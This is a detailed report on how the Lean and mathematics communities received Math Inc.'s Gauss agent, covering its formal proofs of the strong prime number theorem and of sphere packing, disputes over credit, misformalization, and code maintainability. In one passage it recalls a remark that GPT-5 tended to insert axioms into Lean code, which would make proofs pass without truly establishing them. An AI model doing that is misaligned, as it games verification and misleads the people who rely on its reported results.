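# How mathematicians and the Lean community received Math Inc.'s Gauss proof of the strong prime number theorem

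## What Gauss proved and how much of the work was human

The prime number theorem describes how primes become rarer among larger whole numbers. On 11 September 2025 Math Inc., a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced that its software agent Gauss had produced a proof of a sharp version, the strong prime number theorem, in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The mathematicians Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao had set the same goal in January 2024 for PrimeNumberTheoremAnd (PNT+), a project run with volunteers, who had not yet reached it. Over the following months Kontorovich, Tao and others who write mathematics in Lean congratulated the company but also argued about how much of the work humans had done, who should get the credit, whether anyone could reuse the code, and what the result meant for research.

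### Three versions of one theorem

In its simplest form, the prime number theorem is that π(x) ~ x/log x, where π(x) is the number of primes up to x and log is the natural logarithm. This means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as x grows. Carl Friedrich Gauss conjectured this around 1800, and Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin each proved it in 1896, as Klazar (2025) recounts in *Newman's Proof of the Prime Number Theorem*.

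Number theorists often prefer an equivalent form of the theorem, which states that ψ(x) is close to x. Here ψ(x) is the sum of Λ(n) over all n up to x, and Λ(n) is log p when n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise. Versions of the theorem differ in how close ψ(x) must be to x.

| Version | Size of the error ψ(x) − x | Factor multiplying x at x = 10^100, with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No rate | eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of x | no figure |
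| Medium | at most a constant times x · exp(−c (log x)^(1/10)) | 0.18 |
| Strong | at most a constant times x · exp(−c (log x)^(1/2)) | 0.00000026 |

The opening chapter of the PNT+ plan, *Prime Number Theorem And*, describes the medium error term only in words, as better than any power of log x. The exponent 1/10 comes from Kontorovich's slides in *Workshop on PNT+*.

At x = 10^100, log x is about 230. Its tenth root is 1.72 and its square root is 15.2, so with c = 1 the medium version leaves a factor of e^(−1.72), or 18%, and the strong version leaves about one part in four million. The medium factor eventually falls below 1/(log x)^k for every k, but at 10^100 it is still far larger than 1/log x, which is 0.4%. It drops below one in a million only once x has about 110 billion digits, while the strong factor does so at 83 digits.

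The choice c = 1 is only illustrative, and it is generous. *Prime Number Theorem with Remainder Term* (Song and Yao, 2024) verified the strong version in Isabelle, another proof-checking system, with an explicit constant of 1/3653. With that constant, the factor at 10^100 is 0.996, a reduction of only 0.4%.

Both exponents come from the same argument. The Riemann zeta function ζ(s) is a function of a complex number s, and the points where it equals zero control the error in the prime number theorem. One writes ψ(x) as an integral involving ζ′/ζ along a vertical line, then moves the line to the left. Moving it past s = 1 gives the main term x. The rest is the error, which shrinks the further left the line can go. How far it can go depends on how wide a strip one can prove to be free of zeros.

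Suppose that up to height T the strip has width A/(log T)^k. The shifted line then contributes roughly x · exp(−A log x/(log T)^k), and ignoring everything above height T adds an error of roughly x/T. The two terms are about equal when log T is about (log x)^(1/(k+1)). The PNT+ volunteers worked with k = 9, which gives the exponent 1/10, while the classical strip has k = 1, which gives 1/2. So the strong theorem is more or less the medium argument with a wider zero-free strip, which is the hard part to prove.

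### Lean, blueprints and PNT+

Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, in 2013. Formalizing a theorem means writing out a known proof in a language that such a program can check. Lean users build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that volunteers write and review. For large projects, they write a blueprint, a human-readable plan that splits the proof into small lemmas and includes a graph showing how the lemmas depend on each other.

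PNT+ worked from a blueprint and opened to the public on 31 January 2024. Kontorovich explains in *Polymath-type Projects in the age of Formalized Mathematics* that the project was started because a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem will need the Chebotarev density theorem, a far-reaching generalisation of the theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and Mathlib did not yet have even the prime number theorem. The project's page, *PrimeNumberTheoremAnd*, lists the prime number theorem "with classical error term" (the strong version) as the objective and Chebotarev as a stretch goal.

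Every few weeks Kontorovich posted a list of tasks on Zulip, the Lean users' chat forum. Volunteers claimed tasks so that no two people would do the same work, then sent in their code. Kontorovich only had to check that each statement was right, because Lean checked the proof.

The version with no rate was finished on 8 April 2024. The medium version took over a year longer, partly because Mathlib had little complex analysis and the volunteers had to build much of what they needed. A two-week workshop in New York in June 2025 brought it close to completion. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Kontorovich recalls participants "knocking off" the remaining goals for five days, eight hours a day, before he completed the last step himself. The last post in the "MediumPNT is Done!" thread on the project's forum, *PrimeNumberTheorem+*, is dated 29 July 2025.

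The day after Math Inc.'s announcement, Kontorovich (2025) wrote in *Merging with Morph* ("Morph" was an early forum name for the company) that PNT+ seemed to need only the Borel–Carathéodory theorem to reach the strong version. This result in complex analysis bounds the size of an analytic function by a bound on its real part. Kontorovich guessed that it would take about 1,000 lines of Gauss's code. Alastair Irving, a PNT+ volunteer, thought that too optimistic. Irving said the project would also need to expand ζ′/ζ as a sum over nearby zeros and then apply this to the zeta function, which Irving put at about half of Gauss's code. Irving's list is more convincing because those two steps take up whole chapters of Math Inc.'s published blueprint.

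Gauss contributed a proof in Lean, but none of what it proved was new to formal mathematics as a whole. Jeremy Avigad and colleagues had verified the prime number theorem in Isabelle in 2005, John Harrison in HOL Light in 2009, Mario Carneiro in Metamath in 2016, and Manuel Eberl and Lawrence Paulson in Isabelle again in 2018. Song and Yao verified the strong version in 2024. According to Kontorovich, they needed about a month and had a much bigger library of complex analysis to build on than Gauss had.

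### What Math Inc. announced

Jared Duker Lichtman and Jesse Han of Math Inc. presented the result at MIT a week later. The abstract of their talk, *Gauss* (2025), describes it as "completing a challenge" that Kontorovich and Tao had set. *The strong Prime Number Theorem*, Math Inc.'s notes accompanying the code, reports about 25,000 lines of Lean, about 1,100 theorems and definitions, and three weeks of work. Readers soon compared the three weeks with the roughly 18 months of work on PNT+.

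The same notes say that Gauss produced "most of the statements and proofs", and that the company completed the development with "targeted human scaffolding and review of key lemmas and strategies". Much of the later argument was about this admission. So Math Inc. never claimed that the agent had worked alone, but "scaffolding" could mean anything from a one-page outline to a proof with every step spelled out, and people on Zulip wanted to know which.

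### Who wrote what

About an hour after the announcement thread opened, Adam Topaz, a mathematician active in the Lean community, asked how much of the code a language model had written, how much a human had written, and how much a human had edited afterwards. Auguste Poiroux (2025) answered for the company, file by file, in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*.

Gauss generated four files in full. Judging by their names and the matching blueprint chapters, they cover general complex analysis, the expansion of ζ′/ζ, bounds on the zeta function, and the zero-free strip. Math Inc. adapted three others from PNT+, including the one with the strong theorem. There the company changed a few statements, "in particular the exponent", and used Gauss to repair the proofs that broke. Maksym Radziwill, another PNT+ contributor, later compared the files and found that "big chunks" of the project's medium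 proof had gone into Math Inc.'s strong proof with minor changes.

One would expect this from the mathematics. The argument that turns a zero-free strip into an error term hardly changes between the two versions, so Math Inc. could take it from the volunteers. Gauss wrote the Lean code for the wider strip and the analysis it relies on, which PNT+ did not have.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads the effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, followed up on a related question that had gone unanswered, asking whether the company had trained Gauss on the PNT+ code. Poiroux replied that it had not. Matteo Cipollina then asked whether the company had instead included PNT+ material in the agent's instructions, and got no reply in the thread.

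How much of the work was human depends on the blueprint Gauss worked from as well as on the Lean files. Thomas Zhu asked who had written the blueprint, and Poiroux answered that humans had, though "some informal proofs are LLM-generated". Less than an hour later, the number theorist Daniel Litt asked how much of the blueprint's text humans had written. Poiroux replied that "TeX files are written by humans" (TeX is the typesetting language of the blueprint). The two answers are not quite consistent, and Litt never got a proportion.

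Topaz had also asked what "human supervision" meant in practice. Poiroux explained that when Gauss failed to formalize a result, people at the company refined the statements and proofs in the blueprint. Jason Rute, a researcher in machine learning for theorem proving, had noticed how basic many of the lemmas were and asked whether that was because somebody rewrote a lemma's proof as three easier lemmas when the agent got stuck. Topaz agreed that most of the lemmas would be implicit steps in an ordinary proof. He thought Math Inc.'s statement that humans provided the "high-level blueprint" was "pretty generous", but still called the result really impressive.

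The document supports Topaz's account. Math Inc.'s *Strong PNT* (2025) runs to 83 pages and 621 numbered items. Lemma 21 states that the square of a real number is not negative, and Lemma 145 states that e^0 = 1. A better test is 3 + 4 cos θ + cos 2θ ≥ 0, an inequality the proof depends on. It is the classical reason why the zeta function has no zeros close to the edge of the strip. A textbook proves it in one line by noting that the left side equals 2(1 + cos θ)². The blueprint takes eight lemmas (17 to 24), one of which states only that twice a square is not negative. Some entries even suggest which Mathlib result to try.

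Poiroux conceded that the blueprint was "quite dense in comparison to other projects" and described it as an interface for guiding Gauss. The company had worked mainly upwards from the most basic lemmas, and Poiroux said Gauss had improved along the way, so the gaps between steps grew larger closer to the final theorem. The blueprint only partly reflects this. Lemma 616 contains a substantial argument, but Lemma 614 states only that a sum over the empty set is zero.

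When Gauss could not prove a statement, it returned an analysis of the failure. Sometimes the step was too large, sometimes the Lean version did not match the intended meaning, and sometimes the human-written statement was wrong. Poiroux called the mathematician's role "critical" when a step was too large, because somebody had to think of the intermediate statements. When Ching-Tsun Chou asked for a worked example of such a step, Poiroux named the lemma `I_is_antiderivative`, which had ended up with a network of smaller lemmas beneath it.

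The published blueprint still contains an example of the last kind. Lemma 529 has −ζ′/ζ growing like 1/δ just to the right of s = 1. Lemma 531 has the sign reversed and is false as printed, so Lean could not have accepted a proof of it. The error is harmless because the next lemma has the correct sign.

The human share of the work is hard to quantify. Gauss wrote nearly all the new Lean code, which is slow and fiddly work for people. Humans planned the proof in very small steps and broke those steps down further where Gauss failed. The blueprint shows only the final plan, so a reader cannot tell which of its 621 items were there at the start and which people added after a failure. Neither Poiroux nor the project notes gave the number of hours people spent on the work.

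### True theorems that mean the wrong thing

Lean can certify that a proof establishes a statement. It cannot certify that the statement is the one its author had in mind. When the two come apart, the result is a misformalization, and Rute gave the thread a toy example. Suppose the proof needs the fact that one half is less than one, and the agent types this:

`theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num`

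Lean accepts the theorem, but by default it treats 1 and 2 here as natural numbers, and division of natural numbers discards the remainder. So 1/2 is 0, and the theorem amounts to 0 < 1, which is true but doesn't help anyone who needs the fraction.

Rute asked whether Gauss, after misformalizing a statement, committed to the first version it could prove and compounded the error, or kept alternatives open. Poiroux said that such errors had happened a few times, and that in later steps the agent sometimes skipped the bad lemma and sometimes used it. Often a misformalized statement could not be proved at all, and a person had to step in. Poiroux did not say whether Gauss kept several versions going at once.

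People make the same mistake, with or without AI. In February 2025 Irving found that several PNT+ statements allowed a constant to depend on ε when the proof needed one constant that worked for every ε. Kontorovich (2024), in *Outstanding Tasks V6*, traced the error to using the coding assistant Copilot to draft formal statements, and added that mathematicians must take responsibility for what an AI proposes. Kontorovich also passed on a more relaxed view from Christian Szegedy, later of Math Inc., that a wrong statement will cause problems once somebody tries to use it, and the AI can then fix it.

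Later steps in a proof can expose a mistake in a lemma, but nothing comes after the last theorem to expose a mistake there.

Chou asked how the company made sure its Lean statements matched the blueprint. Poiroux answered that people had "manually checked critical Lean statements" and adapted the informal versions where they found a misformalization. Poiroux did not say what made a statement critical or how many of the 1,100 theorems and definitions anyone had read.

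This probably matters little for the headline result. A badly stated lemma with a valid proof is still true, so it cannot make a later theorem false. A sceptic needs to read only the final statement, which is in a file that Math Inc. adapted from PNT+, and the few definitions it uses. The sceptic should also check that the project adds no extra axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. This is a real risk with language models. Matthew Ballard, another Lean contributor, recalled Szegedy remarking that GPT-5 tended to insert axioms into Lean code. Rute asked in the same thread whether SafeVerify, a tool that checks for added axioms and altered theorem statements, could run on the whole project. Nobody there reported trying it.

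Anyone who wants to reuse one of the other thousand or so statements has to read the Lean code itself, because the lemma's name and blueprint entry may not accurately describe what Gauss proved.

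## Who deserves credit for the result

Kontorovich, who had set the goal with Tao, never disputed that Math Inc. had reached it. When Rute asked for his thoughts on 12 September 2025, he replied in the thread Poiroux had opened that the result was "a great achievement" but had "many caveats". He had already had time to consider them, because the company had told him and Tao about the result some weeks before announcing it publicly. He promised a fuller account when he had time, but the thread ended on 25 September without one.

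The closest thing to that account is a paragraph in *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025), an essay he finished the same month. Kontorovich wrote that Gauss "built on the foundations of PNT+" and credited it with substantial progress in complex analysis, including the Borel–Carathéodory theorem. He splits formalization into four jobs. A Decomposer breaks an argument into small steps in ordinary language, a Translator puts the steps into Lean, a Solver proves them, and a Conductor decides what to do when something fails. For the strong theorem, he names Lichtman as the Decomposer and Gauss as the Translator and Solver, but does not say who the Conductor was. Poiroux's answers on Zulip suggest that people at the company did this job, using Gauss's reports of what had gone wrong.

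Math Inc. had described the same work as "completing a challenge". That phrase presents PNT+ as the group that posed the problem, while Kontorovich's presents it as a group that had solved part of it. Both are true, but Kontorovich's is the better summary because the company's gives no hint that the file with the final theorem started out as the volunteers' code. The company did not hide the file's origin, which Poiroux explained within two hours of opening the thread.

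### Three weeks against 18 months

By the numbers alone, Gauss was about 26 times as fast as the volunteers. Rute pointed out that PNT+ had been partly a way for people to learn Lean, and that its participants were not experts. Rute added that Avigad, Harrison and Carneiro had probably formalized the theorem faster in other systems and could certainly do it much faster today.

Rute gave no figures for those proofs. The month that Song and Yao reportedly needed is a better comparison. Gauss's three weeks is only a modest improvement on that, though Gauss had fewer results in complex analysis to build on.

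The two periods also cover different work. The volunteers spent 18 months getting from nothing to the medium version, while Gauss started with that proof and had to get from there to the strong version.

It would help to know how long PNT+ would have needed for the same final part of the work. Rute asked Kontorovich roughly this, but it was among the questions he left unanswered. One small clue is that Radziwill took on the Borel–Carathéodory theorem for PNT+ on 3 October 2025 and submitted a proof three days later. But Radziwill had a blueprint to follow by then, and the theorem was only one of the missing pieces, so the rest could still have been slow.

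Gauss's contribution was still substantial, because the wider zero-free strip was the hard part and PNT+ did not have it. The whole development averages about 1,200 lines a day over three weeks, though some of those lines came from PNT+ and many prove trivialities. Math Inc. could fairly claim that Gauss, with people planning the steps, did in those three weeks the part of the proof that the volunteers had not yet done.

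### Copying, training and permission

After Kontorovich asked for a volunteer to merge Gauss's proof into PNT+, people discussed whether PNT+ was allowed to use Math Inc.'s code. Radziwill pointed out that the company had already reused big chunks of PNT+'s medium proof, such as the lemmas `I1Bound` and `I3Bound`. Nobody in the discussion objected to the copying.

Copying code into a proof is different from training a model on it, which means adjusting the model so that it learns from the code. Poiroux assured Buzzard that the company had not trained Gauss on PNT+. Outsiders cannot check this, and even if it is true, it may not settle whether Gauss relied on a model trained on PNT+. Rute suspected that Gauss might simply run existing language models, in which case one would have to ask the makers of those models what they had trained on.

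Poiroux never replied to Cipollina's question about whether Gauss was given PNT+ material while it worked, but had already inadvertently answered part of it. Gauss repaired the proofs in the files that Math Inc. adapted from PNT+, so it must have had access to at least those files. PNT+ therefore deserves some of the credit, regardless of what was in the training data.

Permission for PNT+ to use Math Inc.'s code took an hour to sort out. Three minutes after Kontorovich asked for a volunteer, the mathematician Johan Commelin asked what licence the code carried, since he had found no mention of one. Kontorovich had not thought of it. He was used to using any theorem he found, with credit. Commelin replied that code would ideally work that way too, but that in the real world one asks a lawyer, and he suggested getting the company to add an open-source licence. Jesse Han then confirmed that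 PNT+ could take whatever it found useful. This informal permission was enough for PNT+, but it doesn't help anyone else who wants to build on the code.

### A volunteer's lost claim

The PNT+ system of claiming tasks fails if somebody outside the project is working on the same ones. Shuhao Song had claimed the Borel–Carathéodory theorem. Kontorovich apologised that Song had been "scooped" in the same message that asked for help with the merge. The apology reads as though Song learned the news when everyone else did, although the organisers had known for weeks. Song almost certainly also wrote the Isabelle proof of the strong version, which is by someone of the same name.

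Rute was more concerned about the beginners. They would have to find another project to learn Lean on, and a company could scoop that one too. The damage was limited in this case because PNT+ still wanted its own proof of the theorem, so the task was open for Radziwill to take in October.

### Sphere packing

Rute's worry came true less than five months later, in a project where people had more to lose.

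In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the E8 lattice is the densest way to pack equal balls in eight-dimensional space. The balls fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. Her proof uses a bound that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies found in 2003. If a well-behaved function f is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin, and its Fourier transform f̂ is never negative, then no packing can be denser than f(0)/f̂(0) times the volume of a ball of radius 1/2. Viazovska constructed a "magic" function for which this bound is exactly π⁴/384. She won a Fields Medal in 2022.

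Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate on exchange in Lausanne, began formalizing the proof in early 2024. Chris Birkbeck, Seewoo Lee, Gareth Ma and Bhavik Mehta joined them, and in June 2025 they opened the project to volunteers. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project had about 20,000 lines of Lean before Gauss completed it. People had written the definitions of a packing and its density, the statement of the main theorem, the construction of the magic function, and much of the theory of modular forms, the highly symmetric functions that Viazovska used to build it. They had not yet proved that the Fourier transform leaves one component of the magic function unchanged and reverses the sign of the other. That proof requires moving an integral along a path that touches the real line, where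 the functions are undefined.

The Sphere Packing Project team welcomed AI and had accepted AI-written code from several sources. Lichtman contacted them in autumn 2025. The project's maintainers recall being amazed to learn that Gauss had filled 30 gaps in the code, including a version of a contour integral that they had struggled with for months. Math Inc. submitted some of these proofs to the project and then stopped communicating, and the team assumed it had lost interest.

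At 10 p.m. on 29 January 2026, Han emailed Hariharan to suggest coffee the next day. Hariharan brought Avigad, by then his doctoral supervisor. Han first asked for help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan suggested finishing the 8-dimensional case first, and Han told him that Gauss had already finished it.

It had taken Gauss five days. The project grew to 80,000 lines, and a clean-up then cut it to 60,000. Line counts overstate Gauss's share of the work, which one could otherwise put at two thirds or more. Hariharan and colleagues found that Gauss often repeated itself and proved facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. When Buzzard asked whether any new definitions had been needed, Birkbeck used another AI tool to list them. There were 161, mostly basic, and Birkbeck thought that people had written all the key ones.

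### The team's objections and the company's reply

In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) considers the formal proof of Viazovska's theorem "close to worthless" on its own, because the theorem's correctness was never in doubt. People had joined the project to understand the mathematics better and to build a library for later work. The project's team and the Lean users who supported it worried that if Math Inc. took the credit and declared the project done, there would be little incentive to tidy Gauss's code into something usable. Avigad writes that it would also have been unfair to present the result as purely a success for AI, because the team, mostly early-career researchers, had spent almost two years on planning and groundwork. He calls what the company did "drive-by proving", a term he takes from Ballard.

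One student had a more immediate problem because the team had planned to base an undergraduate thesis on part of the formalization, as Hariharan said in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*.

In the same article, Poiroux said Math Inc. was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. It then tested the new version on the eight-dimensional proof, and to everyone's surprise Gauss completed the whole proof. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," Poiroux said. He said he understood why it might have looked like deliberate secrecy and promised that the company would be more careful.

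This does not fit perfectly with Math Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*, in which the company writes that, after its early results with the team, it set its sights on "completing the remainder of the project". Finishing the project could have been both a test and a goal. But if it was a goal, the company had something to tell the team before Gauss succeeded, and the surprise explains less of why it didn't.

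### What changed afterwards

Hariharan's team checked that Gauss had not changed the definitions or added axioms, then agreed to a joint announcement, which came on 23 February 2026. Math Inc. wrote that it had "helped" verify the theorem, named the people who had written the blueprint and the definitions, and reported the team's estimate that dimension 8 would otherwise have taken six more months. In a March talk, *Scaling up autoformalization*, Lichtman (2026) said that Gauss had "assisted" the team, a much more modest claim than "completing a challenge". *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, from her university, EPFL, is slightly more dramatic. It describes the team's blueprint first and then gives Gauss "a decisive role".

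The April progress paper is better evidence that the company had changed its approach, because Poiroux co-wrote it. He and the team write that Gauss "directly used" the human code and blueprint, and that its direct route to the theorem did not fully serve the project's aims. They were also cleaning up the code together.

Math Inc. was still guarded about how Gauss had worked. In Hariharan's (2026) thread *Discussion for Autoformalization*, the Lean contributor Eric Wieser asked for a record separating Gauss's changes from the edits Poiroux made by hand when merging. Poiroux identified the exact version of the project that Gauss had started from, so anyone can see what was there before, but said he could share no further history. Wieser said two artificial entries in the history would be enough, one for Gauss's changes and one for Poiroux's, but got no reply in the thread.

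### How the two cases differ

The organisers of both projects had similar warning. Kontorovich and Tao knew some weeks before the public did, and Hariharan knew 24 days before. But Hariharan's team had been working with Math Inc. and had good reason to expect news, so the silence felt like a breach to them, as it could not have to the PNT+ organisers.

For the strong prime number theorem, Math Inc. wrote its own detailed blueprint and revised it whenever Gauss got stuck. For dimension 8, Poiroux said, the company left the volunteer team's blueprint unchanged and gave Gauss no mathematical hints, asking only for technical jobs such as an upgrade to a newer version of Lean. So Gauss worked more independently than before, and the mathematical planning it relied on came from the volunteers, not Math Inc.'s staff. That strengthens both the company's claim for its software and the team's claim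 to credit.

Formalizing sphere packing could also earn more recognition than formalizing the strong prime number theorem. Others had already verified the strong prime number theorem in Isabelle, while Math Inc. could call sphere packing the only formalization of a Fields Medal-winning result from this century. Hariharan and Lee, two of the sphere packing project's leaders, were still students, so a first result mattered more to them than to Kontorovich or Tao.

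Gauss's claim to sole credit is strongest for the 24-dimensional proof. Poiroux said that the company gave Gauss only the published paper, and that Gauss produced about 120,000 lines from it in two weeks. But the proof builds on the eight-dimensional result, as Avigad notes, and so indirectly on the team's work.

### A wider argument about credit

The joint announcement did not satisfy everyone. In *AI and formalization*, the mathematical physicist John Baez (2026) quoted a furious comment by Patrick Massot, a mathematician and long-time Lean contributor. Massot wrote that AI companies, "and especially MathInc", would turn the field into a "giant radioactive wasteland", and he advised young people to choose "less shiny projects" that companies were less likely to destroy. Baez thought influential mathematicians should instead keep rewarding people who pursue understanding.

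David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a start-up, makes a more careful argument about incentives in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He says mathematicians reward whoever proves a theorem first and give almost no credit to those who later make it intelligible. Math Inc. had "captured the prize", so in his view nobody would gain by cleaning up. Bessis had similarly announced his own best theorem on a conference slide and never written it up, which left others no reason to do so. His prediction looks too gloomy for sphere packing, where the team did carry on, but its members had already put two years into the project and had a further paper to write. Newcomers would have much less reason to take on such work.

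By June 2026 mathematicians were trying to set rules. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) object to press releases that play up automated tools and undervalue the human work behind them, which they say often hurts students and early-career mathematicians most. They oppose training models on mathematicians' work without consent. They also say that only people should get credit, never automated systems. Under that rule, credit would go to Poiroux, Lichtman and their colleagues rather than Gauss. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, as did Avigad's institute in July and the Mathlib Initiative in September. Its recommendations are voluntary, and none directly covers a company that is about to finish a theorem it knows a team of students is working on.

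## Whether the generated code can be reused and maintained

Lean users started reading Gauss's code within about an hour of the announcement. Nobody doubted that it proved the theorem, but they wanted to know whether anyone else could build on it. PNT+ had intended from the start for others to build on its own code. The day before the project opened to the public, Nash (2024), in *Upstreaming to Mathlib*, urged contributors to upstream as much of their work as possible, meaning to contribute it to Mathlib. Nash warned that this was a lot more work but said it would benefit everyone.

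### What readers found

In the thread Poiroux opened, Matthew Ballard wrote, "Those are some monster proof bodies." Math Inc.'s totals average only about 23 lines per theorem or definition, so there must also be a great many very short proofs.

David Renshaw ran a program that checks, at every step of every proof in a project, whether a single existing lemma would finish the proof. Two of the top three findings were lemmas that followed trivially from more general ones. The third was a duplicate of another lemma in the project, with `_cast` added to its name. Renshaw concluded that there was plenty of room to compress the code, but did not estimate how much of it was redundant.

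Filippo Nuccio searched the code for the words `structure` and `class` and found neither. In Lean, a structure bundles data with the conditions the data must satisfy, so later theorems can use both as one object. A class is a structure that Lean can look up automatically. Nuccio would have expected a human team to create some structures or classes on a project of this size, as a record of the concepts it had developed. Rute counted about 30 definitions, all basic and some trivial, and suspected that Math Inc. had chosen this theorem because the definitions it needed already existed.

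The missing structures are probably a less serious flaw than they sound, because the subject may not need many. The plan that PNT+ later adopted for the same theorem, in Prime Number Theorem And's *Third Approach*, also defines only particular functions, sets and numbers. Rute pointed out that Fermat's Last Theorem would be a much harder test. Buzzard said he would be "elated" if Math Inc. beat him to that theorem, but was unsure how well such systems would handle definitions in Mathlib's style.

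Alfredo Moreira-Rosa, a software engineer, blamed the instructions given to the AI. In Moreira-Rosa's experience, AI writes working but flat code by default, and produces proper abstractions when given a file describing the project's standards. Moreira-Rosa had no example in Lean. Ballard had come to a similar but narrower view, that AI could probably fill in the basic lemmas about a new structure if an expert specified it. People would still have to invent the concepts.

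Buzzard asked whether the code passed Mathlib's linters, programs that flag code likely to be badly formed or hard to maintain. In Kontorovich's thread about merging the two projects, Irving replied that Math Inc. had switched most of them off, including the one that detects unused variables. As a result, some of Gauss's theorems have hypotheses that their proofs never use. These theorems are true, but anyone who applies one has to prove the unnecessary hypothesis first, and cannot use the theorem when that hypothesis is false.

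Kim Morrison, who helps maintain Mathlib, proposed testing whether Gauss could upgrade its own project to the latest PNT+ and to version 4.22.0 of Lean and Mathlib. The upgrade was not trivial, since Morrison had found that it caused an error in the complex analysis file. Morrison called this kind of repair a "sine qua non" for AI systems to take part in the wider Lean ecosystem. Nobody from Math Inc. replied in the thread, and there is no public sign that the company ever ran the test on this code. Gauss later handled a Lean upgrade during the sphere packing work, which suggests that it could do such repairs by then.

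### Why tidy a proof that Lean has accepted?

Radziwill asked what the point of tidying the code was. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, so a later theorem cannot depend on how somebody proved an earlier one. Radziwill agreed that a project should consist of small, well-stated propositions, as a good paper does, but asked why the proofs should be short if the statements are good.

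Lawrence Wu guessed that a computer takes a few orders of magnitude longer to check Gauss's version, but nobody in the thread had measured this. Ruben Van de Velde thought people exaggerated how much Mathlib's reviewers value short proofs. The reviewers want independent parts of a proof to become separate lemmas, mathematically trivial steps to take little code, and nobody to prove the same thing twice. Shorter proofs are often a side effect.

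Buzzard gave the best answer to Radziwill's actual question, because his answer applies to the proofs as well as the statements. Lean's developers do not try to keep new versions compatible with old code, so Mathlib's maintainers spend time every day repairing what the latest changes break, and a fragile proof can delay everyone. Buzzard wrote that this matters a great deal to someone who wants a "usable artifact", but not to someone who only wants to say "I did this".

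Someone also has to understand the proof when it breaks. In a discussion that Irving (2025) started in *Upstreaming*, Morrison explained that the authors' names at the top of a Mathlib file serve partly as a list of people to ask for help. A maintainer of code that Gauss wrote would have to find someone who had since studied the proof, or run an AI system again.

Human-written code also needs cleanup and upgrades. Kontorovich (2024), in *restarting progress*, made cleaning up the existing PNT+ code a high priority because there was "an awful lot" of it by different people. Radziwill admitted to "polluting" the medium proof with "write-only" code. Upgrades can be easy, and Gouëzel (2024), in *mathlib bump*, reported that one had mostly meant deleting lines because Lean could now finish those steps by itself. But by January 2026 that thread had grown to 145 messages. Gauss differed in how quickly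 it could add more code to maintain.

Tao expected proofs that humans had written or reorganised to be a better starting point than pure AI output for extending the prime number theorem to the Chebotarev density theorem, at least at the higher levels of the argument. For routine technical lemmas, he was happy to use any tool that worked. His prediction was still untested in January 2026, when Tao (2026) wrote in *Personal log* that the Chebotarev project needed an expert to propose a sensible route. Kontorovich answered that the tools from the medium version might be enough. If he is right, the project may not need Gauss's part of the proof.

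Buzzard was more worried about what companies would do with other theorems. On 6 October 2025 he wrote that Math Inc. was talking to several groups, some of them working on mathematics he wanted in Mathlib. He was "genuinely scared" that AI systems would prove useful theorems with poor code, and that their owners would publish a blog post and move on. The Lean community would then accumulate technical debt, the later work that hasty code creates.

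How serious the maintenance burden is depends on who has to maintain the code. AINTLIB, a more recent number theory library with blueprints on Chris Birkbeck's site, relies on AI agents for maintenance. It moves to the newest Mathlib every day, while Claude agents clean up, generalise and split results. Its standards are deliberately lower than Mathlib's, as it allows AI reviewers and placeholders for missing proofs. The project's description gives no figures for how often the code breaks or how much human time maintenance takes. If the approach works, it would mostly address Buzzard's worry about maintenance labour, but it would do less to address Tao's concern about whether people could see how to extend an argument.

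### Moving the proof into PNT+

Rute had suggested it would be informative to see how easily others could clean up Gauss's code and bring it into PNT+, and doing so turned out not to be easy.

Irving estimated that PNT+ needed about half the code, more than ten times Kontorovich's figure of 1,000 lines. Irving also saw little value in copying the code unless somebody would tidy it to Mathlib's standard, which looked like "a fairly thankless task" because there were so many tiny lemmas.

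An hour later Tao proposed starting with a new blueprint designed for people, inspired by Math Inc.'s version, that would highlight the main intermediate results, such as the Borel–Carathéodory theorem. Volunteers could still port the more technical steps almost unchanged. He called this an accidental test of how to import one formalization project into another written in a very different style, and thought it might reveal goals that PNT+ had never stated.

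On 25 September Kontorovich announced that a volunteer, Preston T, would bring Math Inc.'s blueprint into PNT+ and that others would then take on the proofs as new tasks. So PNT+ mainly reused the human-written blueprint and planned to replace much of Gauss's Lean code.

The new PNT+ blueprint is far more compact than Math Inc.'s. The Borel–Carathéodory theorem is item 133 in Math Inc.'s document, although the first 26 items are mostly facts about logarithms and cosines for use elsewhere. In the PNT+ blueprint, the theorem is the eighth item in its section. Math Inc. used eight lemmas to prove the inequality 3 + 4 cos θ + cos 2θ ≥ 0, while the PNT+ blueprint uses one.

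When Radziwill took up the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, he promised to "pay attention to code quality this time". He later suggested sending results to Mathlib as the work went along, so that the project wouldn't end up with a huge pile of code that nobody wanted to review. Kontorovich reviewed the finished proof more thoroughly than usual, and Radziwill submitted a version to Mathlib on 10 October.

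The proof was still waiting in January, when Radziwill said in Rossi's (2026) thread *Math-Inc Pulls* that it had become much simpler but had been stuck in review for almost three months. Van de Velde explained that it was not in the review queue because nobody had updated it to Lean's new module system, which changes how files declare what they share. At least part of the delay therefore came from the maintenance problem Buzzard had described, here affecting a carefully written human proof.

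Mathlib can accept contributions more quickly. On 29 November 2025, Irving proposed moving some PNT+ results into Mathlib. They concerned ψ and the related function θ, where θ(x) is the sum of log p over the primes p up to x. Mathlib had accepted two of the submissions by 14 December and a third by 27 December. Irving had already tidied some of this code, and the results were useful even without the prime number theorem.

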